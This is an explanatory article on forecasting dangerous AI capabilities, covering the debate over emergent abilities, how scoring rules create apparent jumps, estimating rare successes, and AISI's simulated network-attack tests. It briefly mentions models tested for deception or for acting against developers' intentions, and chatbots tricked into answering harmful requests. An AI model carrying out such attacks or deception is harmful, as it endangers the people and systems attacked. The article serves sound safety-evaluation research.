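# Telling genuine discontinuities from measurement artifacts when forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

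## What counts as a discontinuity, and why forecasters disagree

In AI forecasting, a discontinuity is a change in a system's abilities that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. The term is mostly used about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers and governments want to know in advance when such a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Tests on today's models give reasonable warning of what the next ones will do if these abilities grow gradually, but may give none if the abilities appear suddenly.

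Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often abilities really arrive all at once. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly a result of people using "emergence" to mean several different things.

### Smooth averages and uneven tasks

Scale is the size of a training effort, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the number of computing operations. Researchers usually measure progress in training by the pre-training loss, which is the model's average error at predicting the next token. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

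*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, a model's loss follows L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. The loss follows similar laws as data and computing operations increase, and some of the trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few cheap models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a far more expensive one. But these laws summarise past observations, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may break down at scales nobody has yet tried.

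Loss does not measure whether a model can do a particular job. Researchers test that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores often change much less predictably than loss as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlights this contrast. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version scored 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, stayed below 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU (guessing gives 25%) at every size under 6 billion parameters, and reached 60% at 280 billion. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model has learned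 to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

### What dangerous-capability evaluations are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's intentions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks on computer systems, deception, manipulation and help with acquiring weapons among the abilities to test for. It proposes using the results to help decide whether and how to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders, and how closely to guard it against theft.

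Before a large training run, developers evaluate weaker models, either earlier ones or small experimental ones, and try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. They then test the new model at regular intervals during the run and again before release. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying the run, pausing it, or training a smaller model. The initial forecast is the most vulnerable to discontinuities because it depends on weaker models showing some trace of the ability. GPT-3's smaller versions, for example, could do almost none of the addition that the largest one could.

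### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the dispute its present form. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random guessing until some critical scale and then climbs well above it. Wei and colleagues likened this to a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Physicists use the term more strictly, for a change that becomes infinitely sharp as the system grows without limit, and a steep benchmark curve does not establish that.

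One of their examples, Word in Context, shows how badly forecasts could fail. It tests whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, so the developers' reading of the flat curve was sensible but wrong.

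Wei and colleagues were more careful than some later arguments suggest. They recognized that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary between models. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, were still close to guessing, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also saw that a score giving no credit for partly correct answers could hide steady improvement. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss was already falling at model sizes where the headline score was flat. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

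### Three claims that need separating

Someone who calls an ability emergent may mean that a score rose steeply, that nobody could have forecast the rise, or that the model reorganised internally. Each of these can occur without the others. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) distinguishes steepness from unpredictability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that only internal reorganisation should be called emergence.

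A steep rise in a score does not necessarily mean that anything inside the model has been reorganised. If a sum counts as wrong whenever any digit is wrong, the share of correct sums can rise sharply while the chance of getting each digit right rises only slowly. A steep rise may also be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies abilities that arrive abruptly during training while the loss declines smoothly, and describes a method that uses changes inside the model to forecast when they will arrive. The method raised no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had set up so that the ability would never arrive.

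Scores can also be hard to forecast even when they don't jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand models from a public leaderboard. The pooled curve showed no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, but above a certain size (roughly 84 billion parameters for the harder tests) further gains became unpredictable, and on some tests scores fell. Pooling models from many developers could easily hide a jump within any one model family, so the study is better evidence that gradual curves can be unpredictable than that jumps are rare.

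Finally, reorganisation can leave the overall curve smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the test examples by how the loss on each one changed during training. Some groups improved abruptly and together. One group corresponded to learning to carry a digit, and it showed up only after the researchers split the loss into separate directions of change in the model's parameters. The total loss stayed smooth because many sudden drops at different times add up to a smooth line. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from patterns in the loss and not from examining the mechanism, but it suggests that a smooth curve is weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened. Krakauer and colleagues do not require emergence to be abrupt. They define it as a system coming to allow a simpler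 description, as when engineers describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass instead of tracking every molecule.

The claims can also be true together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may slowly learn several prerequisites and then combine them into a new internal circuit, while a pass-or-fail score makes the change look even sharper. So even when a scoring rule exaggerated a jump, the model may still have changed internally. For early warning, unpredictability matters most. Steepness matters because it shortens the time to react, and reorganisation matters mainly because it might be visible before the score moves.

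### Four places to see a jump

"Sudden" also needs an axis, and people who disagree about emergence are often looking at different ones.

Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so each point on their graphs is a separate model. Because large models are expensive, there are few points. GPT-3's addition score rose from 8% to 80% over a thirteenfold increase in parameters, but those two scores alone cannot show whether the ability grew steadily or appeared at one size.

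Developers can track changes more closely within a single training run, because they can save and test many intermediate versions of the model. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early, fails on new examples for a long stretch, and then fairly quickly starts getting them right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, recounts how researchers traced the circuit responsible and found that it grew gradually while the test score was flat. Researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in small, closed problems such as modular arithmetic, and nobody has yet shown that the numerical findings carry over to the training of large language models.

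Most policymakers see a third axis, the sequence of models that companies release. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, had doubled about every seven months over six years. A new release may differ from the last in size, data, post-training and available tools all at once. A model far above the trend is therefore a surprise whatever the cause, but the surprise alone is not evidence that scale produced a new capability.

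The last axis is elicitation, the set of methods used to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator can change the prompt, add tools or allow more computing time, and the same model may suddenly succeed. Bengio and colleagues illustrate unpredictable emergence with a jump of this kind, the sharp improvement in adding large numbers when people prompted models to work step by step. The effect of elicitation can depend on model size. Wei and colleagues found that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. For safety purposes, a jump from better prompting still counts as real because an attacker can use the better prompt too, but it means the earlier score underestimated the model's capability.

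### The three main positions

Wei and colleagues represent the view that some abilities appear only once models reach a certain scale. On this view, a model below that scale lacks something the task requires, such as enough layers to carry out a long chain of steps, and its score is little help in predicting what a larger model will do.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps mainly to the scoring rule, and partly to test sets too small to register rare successes. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give an answer full credit or none. They argue that changing the rule makes the improvement smooth and predictable.

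*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes apparent breakthroughs to chance differences between training runs. Near the size where a breakthrough seems to occur, runs that differ only in their starting random numbers split into a group that mostly succeeds and a group that mostly fails. Each success is real, but scale changes the probability of success, and that probability can change gradually even when a graph with one run per size shows a leap.

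Each explanation calls for a different approach to forecasting. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters need a finer score and more test items. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a finer score will not be enough, and the forecast has to be a probability estimated from repeated runs. If abilities unlock at thresholds, neither approach may help much, and forecasters would have to look for some sign inside the model. The three explanations are compatible, and different abilities may well need different ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some but not all reported jumps. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

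### What each mistake costs

A developer that dismisses a real jump as a quirk of scoring will keep treating low scores in small models as reassuring, and the first clear evidence of a dangerous ability may come from a finished model, possibly one already in use. Other hazardous industries learned much from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that AI developers can do the same: some possible harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible, and abilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist.

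Believing in a false jump also does harm. A developer may delay a training run, restrict a useful product, or assign its security staff to a threat that is no closer than before. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. A company or agency that announces a sudden leap, and later has to explain that someone had changed the test, will find it harder to be believed the next time.

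A missed catastrophe is worse than an unnecessary delay, which is a reason to set alarms to go off early, but people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. The danger can also be real even when the jump in scores is an artifact. If an attack works only when every step is correct, an all-or-nothing score measures the practical danger quite well. A model that reached that point gradually is as dangerous as one that got there suddenly, though a better measurement could have given more warning of the gradual progress.

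## How the scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

The argument that scoring rules create many apparent jumps is mostly arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls smoothly as models grow, then calculate the score each model should get on a short answer. The resulting curve looks like the published examples of emergence.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

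loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is below zero.

Kaplan and colleagues' law has this form, with α = −0.076. Since the loss on a token is −log p, a model with N parameters picks the correct token with probability

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which creeps up towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose a test requires an answer L tokens long and gives credit only for an exact match. If every token is equally hard and an error on one makes an error on the next no more likely, the chance of getting them all right is

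exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

For an answer of five tokens, the numbers look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 42, even though each step reduces the expected number of wrong tokens by exactly one. Below the top row, the exact-match score is almost useless as a guide to progress. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.30 would score about 0.2%, which can easily come out as zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

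The right-hand column is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the average distance is about L(1 − p), which is proportional to the per-token error rate.

On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, a larger L shifts the exact-match curve towards bigger models without changing its shape. The curve's steepness depends on α, which limits how much the derivation can explain. For the formula to produce GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, the loss per token on those sums must have fallen by a factor of about 11, whatever the value of L. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the model's overall loss would have fallen by only 18% over the same range of sizes. So exact-match scoring can explain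 why the smaller models appeared unable to add, but GPT-3's addition also improved much faster than its prediction of text in general. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument requires only smooth improvement. But a forecaster needs to know how fast performance on the particular task will improve, and can't get that from overall loss.

### The step in multiple-choice grading

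Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. The model gives each option a probability, and the grader awards 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, four successively larger models might give the correct option probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their grades would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the grade jumps between the second and third models, where the probability rises least.

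The Brier score avoids this jump by measuring the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. With two options, it simplifies to (1 − q)², where q is the probability of the correct option, and lower is better. The four models would get 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20.

A benchmark averages over many questions, though, so abrupt changes in the grades on individual questions produce a jump in the average only if many of them happen at about the same model size. If the changes are spread across model sizes, the average climbs gradually. The multiple-choice explanation therefore needs the extra assumption that many changes happen at similar model sizes, which the exact-match explanation doesn't need.

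Some scores that look graded can also change abruptly. BLEU, a common score for machine translation, measures how well a text matches a reference on runs of one, two, three and four words, then multiplies the results together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words.

### Three tests from 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models that are now several generations old, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any model.

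"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested GPT-3, which could be queried directly in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models were given two worked examples, then asked to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers or add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. Each extra digit in the answer multiplied the exact-match score by a similar fraction but added a similar amount to the edit distance, roughly as predicted. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

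Both scores were computed from the same outputs, so the scoring rule alone must explain the difference in shape. It is less clear how smooth the underlying improvement was. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, and a line through four points can look smooth even if something abrupt happened between two of them.

For models they could not query, the researchers reanalysed published results on BIG-Bench. They measured how jump-like each curve was with an emergence score that BIG-Bench's creators had devised:

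emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes).

The sign is positive if the best result came from a larger model than the worst. The value is low for a steady climb and high for a long flat stretch followed by a leap. Of the 39 scoring rules preferred by BIG-Bench tasks, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this measure. The researchers also checked a list of emergent abilities labelled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 emergence paper. Only 4 of the 39 rules appeared in it, and multiple-choice grade and exact string match together accounted for the 92% of cases mentioned earlier.

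The emergence score is crude. Berti and colleagues note that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, even though most people would call the last step a jump. If the first three had scored 5%, 6% and 7%, the same final result would have given 85. The score therefore depends more on small differences among weak models than on the size of the jump. The 92% figure is limited too, because it depends on how often BIG-Bench uses each rule. If most tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grading, most jumps will appear under those rules whatever their cause.

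The most informative part of the BIG-Bench analysis compares two scores on the same tasks. The researchers picked tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice grade, and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the same models' Brier scores instead. Some of the labelled jumps may also have been due to chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations in which to find a striking curve (the paper's own total of about a million is too high).

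In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters produced similar curves when they got credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

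The paper's claims became more modest between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities are "created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the final version, they say only that the choice of metric can explain these abilities, and add that language models may still have genuine ones. The publicity went further than either version. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer says of human-level general AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper's evidence comes from experiments on arithmetic, old benchmark results and small image models, which is thin support for that claim.

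### How well the argument holds up

Errors on different tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In an addition problem, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. The more errors cluster, the less the scoring rule can explain a jump in the score. If an answer has five tokens and per-token accuracy is 70%, the exact-match score is 17% when errors are independent. When errors always occur together, the score is also 70%, so a jump in it means that per-token accuracy jumped too.

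Later work confirms that the p^L formula, which assumes a constant, independent error rate per token, describes real models poorly. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave about 200,000 prompts to DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, covering eight repetitive tasks such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. They fitted the results much better by assuming that small errors accumulate in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier tokens, and produce a wrong token once they pass a threshold. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks before it declines. Their formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, apparently because the model changed its method with the length of the numbers, but it worked when the prompt forced the model to use a single method. Raju and Netrapalli varied task length, not model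 size, so their results undermine the p^L formula without showing whether abilities jump with scale.

Outside arithmetic, the number of tokens is often the wrong exponent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate at a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text, and that models often correct themselves midway. Under exact match, one wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong, but *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that most language tasks fail only when the intended meaning can no longer be recovered. A formula that counts every token will make weak models look worse than they are on these tasks.

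If a researcher can create or remove a jump by changing the metric, they can also choose the metric to fit their conclusion, so the smooth curve isn't necessarily the true one. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post answering critics of the 2022 paper, Wei says that partial credit is often arbitrary. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still no use. Edit distance doesn't even measure numerical closeness, since 37 and 98 are both one digit away from 38. A forecaster can reduce the risk of picking a convenient score by choosing the finer score before seeing the larger model's results, and by checking that it predicts the score that matters. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even under continuous metrics, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the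 Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported an example.

For early warning, the most serious weakness is that a smooth curve may not have been predictable in advance, since fitting a curve to existing models' results is much easier than predicting the next model's result. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could be used to predict exact-match or multiple-choice results. On some of his own team's emergent tasks, loss had fallen early, but the team still could not use it to predict when the headline score would rise.

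Some of the strongest evidence on this point comes from *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely a model's score tracked the amount of computing used to train it. On the ARC Challenge science questions, the first score was the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, and about 90% of questions had a correlation with computing above 0.75. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options cut that share to 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore it, and using plain accuracy lowered it further.

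Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets 0.5, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each tempting wrong answer as well as the right one, and averaging over many questions does not cancel the errors. This weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that switching to the Brier score makes improvement predictable. A continuous score removes the artificial step, but computing it may already discard information a forecaster needs.

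### When only complete success is dangerous

The strongest safety objection is that this arithmetic, though correct, is not reassuring. Suppose a harmful project has 20 independent steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A success rate of 0.90 per step gives a 12% chance of finishing. At 0.95 the chance is 36%, and at 0.99 it is 82%. An evaluator who scores each step would see a good model get slightly better, even though the project has gone from probably failing to probably succeeding. The all-or-nothing score measures this danger correctly, and partial credit would understate the change. Wei makes the same point about ordinary uses, saying that exact match is what people ultimately want from many tasks.

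Scores on single steps can make rapid progress look like stagnation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers how long a task a model can complete at a fixed success rate. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error can be repaired, a model completes H steps with probability p^H. It has a 50% chance of success when H = log 0.5 / log p, which is between 6 and 7 steps at p = 0.90, about 69 at 0.99, and about 138 at 0.995. On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look like a plateau, even though it doubles the length of task the model can complete at a 50% success rate.

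A defender of smooth metrics can reply that this is a reason to measure the success rate on each step and then multiply the rates. Anyone who knew that the per-step rate was 0.90 and rising could have foreseen success on the 20-step project. An evaluator can report both the all-or-nothing score, which describes the danger on the day of the test, and the per-step score, which shows how that danger is changing.

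Cyber tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how pass-or-fail scoring can hide gradual progress. One test, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and the best single run across all token limits reached 22. No model finished, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero throughout. AISI later found that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

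Counting completed steps showed progress well before the first complete attack. It could not predict when that attack would happen, because the remaining steps might have been harder or easier than the early ones, and because results also depended on the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so a model that can complete an attack on one might still fail against a well-guarded company.

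### When measuring the steps is not enough

Multiplying the success rates of many steps magnifies any error in the forecast. If a developer can predict only that the next model's per-step success rate will be between 0.87 and 0.93, its chance of completing 20 steps could be from 6% to 23%. That forecast is still useful, but it is much less precise than the per-step one.

The simple product also assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices each failure, and can retry once with the same chance of success. It then gets through each step 99% of the time, which raises its chance of finishing 20 steps from 12% to 82%. An evaluator who measured only first attempts would badly underestimate the danger. The ability to notice mistakes can also improve from one model to the next, so the completion rate could jump while first-attempt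 accuracy hardly changes.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind method that divides a task into milestones, starts the model from a prepared state at each one, and multiplies the success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. They applied it to ten tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared the estimates with 100 complete runs of each task. When a run counted as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test, and for seven tasks the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval. The estimates were too low because models were reaching the right answer by routes that the milestones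 did not cover. The researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order, so the method would probably do worse on open-ended ones.

An attacker can also try many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress each failure erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a project with k milestones, each with the same small chance p of success per attempt. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about B·p^k. If the attacker keeps all earlier progress, it is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows far faster with B. The paper applies this to published results in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under the paper's assumptions, those results support a claim that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts if failures erase all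 progress, but over only 10 attempts if progress is kept.

Finally, steps may succeed or fail together. If all 20 steps depend on the same piece of knowledge, and the model has it in 90% of attempts, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole project. The product rule would give 12%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that a limit on the average success rate at each milestone cannot rule this out. The limit has to hold after every possible history of earlier successes and failures, which tests from prepared states do not check. Complete runs do reveal this dependence, but when successes are rare, an evaluator needs a great many runs to see even one.

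## Getting a signal from models that score near zero

A model that fails every run of a test may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed so rarely that the evaluator hasn't seen it happen. If the success rate rises tenfold between two models, from 0.01% to 0.1%, a test of 100 runs will still most likely show zero successes for both.

### What a score of zero rules out

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n straight failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 3/n, or about 3% for 100 failures. By the same arithmetic, if the true rate is 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

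| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

The last column matters because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying. Long tests also make large samples expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one run of AISI's simulated network attack at $3,000 to $5,000, so 3,000 runs would cost $9 million to $15 million.

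The bound also applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that the evaluator used. If the evaluator asks 100 different questions once each, the bound limits only the average success rate, and the model might still get one particular question right half the time. If the model always picks its most probable next token, it will usually repeat the same answer, so further attempts at the same question add little information.

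### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at the hardest questions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called PassUntil to improve a test's resolution, which it defines as the smallest difference in probability the test can detect. The evaluator samples and checks answers until the model has succeeded r times (once or twice in practice) or reached a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. If the r-th success comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is r/K.

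Hu and colleagues forecast from these rates with the exact-match formula in the form exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. Plotting log(−log(rate)) against log N then gives a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to small models and extend to larger ones.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted curves to the results from models with up to 1.5 billion, and used them to forecast the largest model's score in each series. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the forecast for one series was 5.987% and the measured value was 5.990%. That relative error of 0.05% is the paper's headline figure, but it is the best of four forecasts made by fitting a separate curve to each question. The other three missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. Fitting one line to the benchmark average gave errors of 9% to 21%.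 The results are still impressive for success rates as low as 0.3%, but the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

The estimate r/K is also too high on average when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, and stopping at the second gives about 0.2%. The forecasts and the measured values both use this estimate, so close agreement between them does not prove that either is accurate.

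PassUntil also found that on five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows. A forecaster who extended the straight line from small models would have underestimated the larger ones, which is the dangerous kind of error. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so even this method couldn't measure their success rates. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses swamp the small improvements it is meant to detect.

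Later work explains how success grows as one model makes more attempts. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. Averages over a benchmark improve much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to problems with tiny success rates. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have a success rate of 10% per attempt and the other half 0.1%. On average, a model will solve about 33% of the problems within 10 attempts, 55% within 100 and 82% within 1,000. After 100 attempts it has solved nearly all the easy problems, so further gains come almost entirely from the hard ones.

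Problems in real benchmarks vary in difficulty. The paper proves that the average follows a power law, −log(average success) ≈ ak^−b, when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The law held for small open models on 128 mathematics problems and for most of the commercial chatbots that researchers tried to trick into answering 159 harmful requests. Success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law predicts, because every request eventually worked and there was no tail of very hard requests.

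To forecast b from few attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates on individual problems. They treat a problem with no successes as having a rate somewhere below one over the number of attempts. In simulations, this cut the relative error in b by a factor of about ten compared with the usual curve fit. But the method cannot distinguish a problem the model solves once in a million attempts from one it can never solve. It also forecasts only the results of more attempts by the same model, not the abilities of the next model.

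More sampling doesn't help if every failure has the same cause. Coding agents, for example, work by issuing commands to a computer. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants or agents, score near zero on realistic coding tasks however many attempts they get, because they can't reliably write a command in the required format. After the same 1,000 steps of further training, three base models solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. Repeated sampling beforehand would not have predicted the jump or shown which model would gain the most.

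### Extrapolating to rarer outputs

A developer faces a related problem when it has tested a model on a thousand queries and is about to release it to users who will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the worst query in a large deployment.

They first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model gives the harmful response. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores the share S of queries scoring above ψ should follow

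log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores, then set S to 1/n to predict the worst score among n queries. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

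The main experiment covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The average error over all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that extrapolated the tail.

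Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Sampling full answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampling from the altered model, and then correcting for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one thousandth of a success. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate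 of one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it will miss any kind of harmful answer that the altered model doesn't produce.

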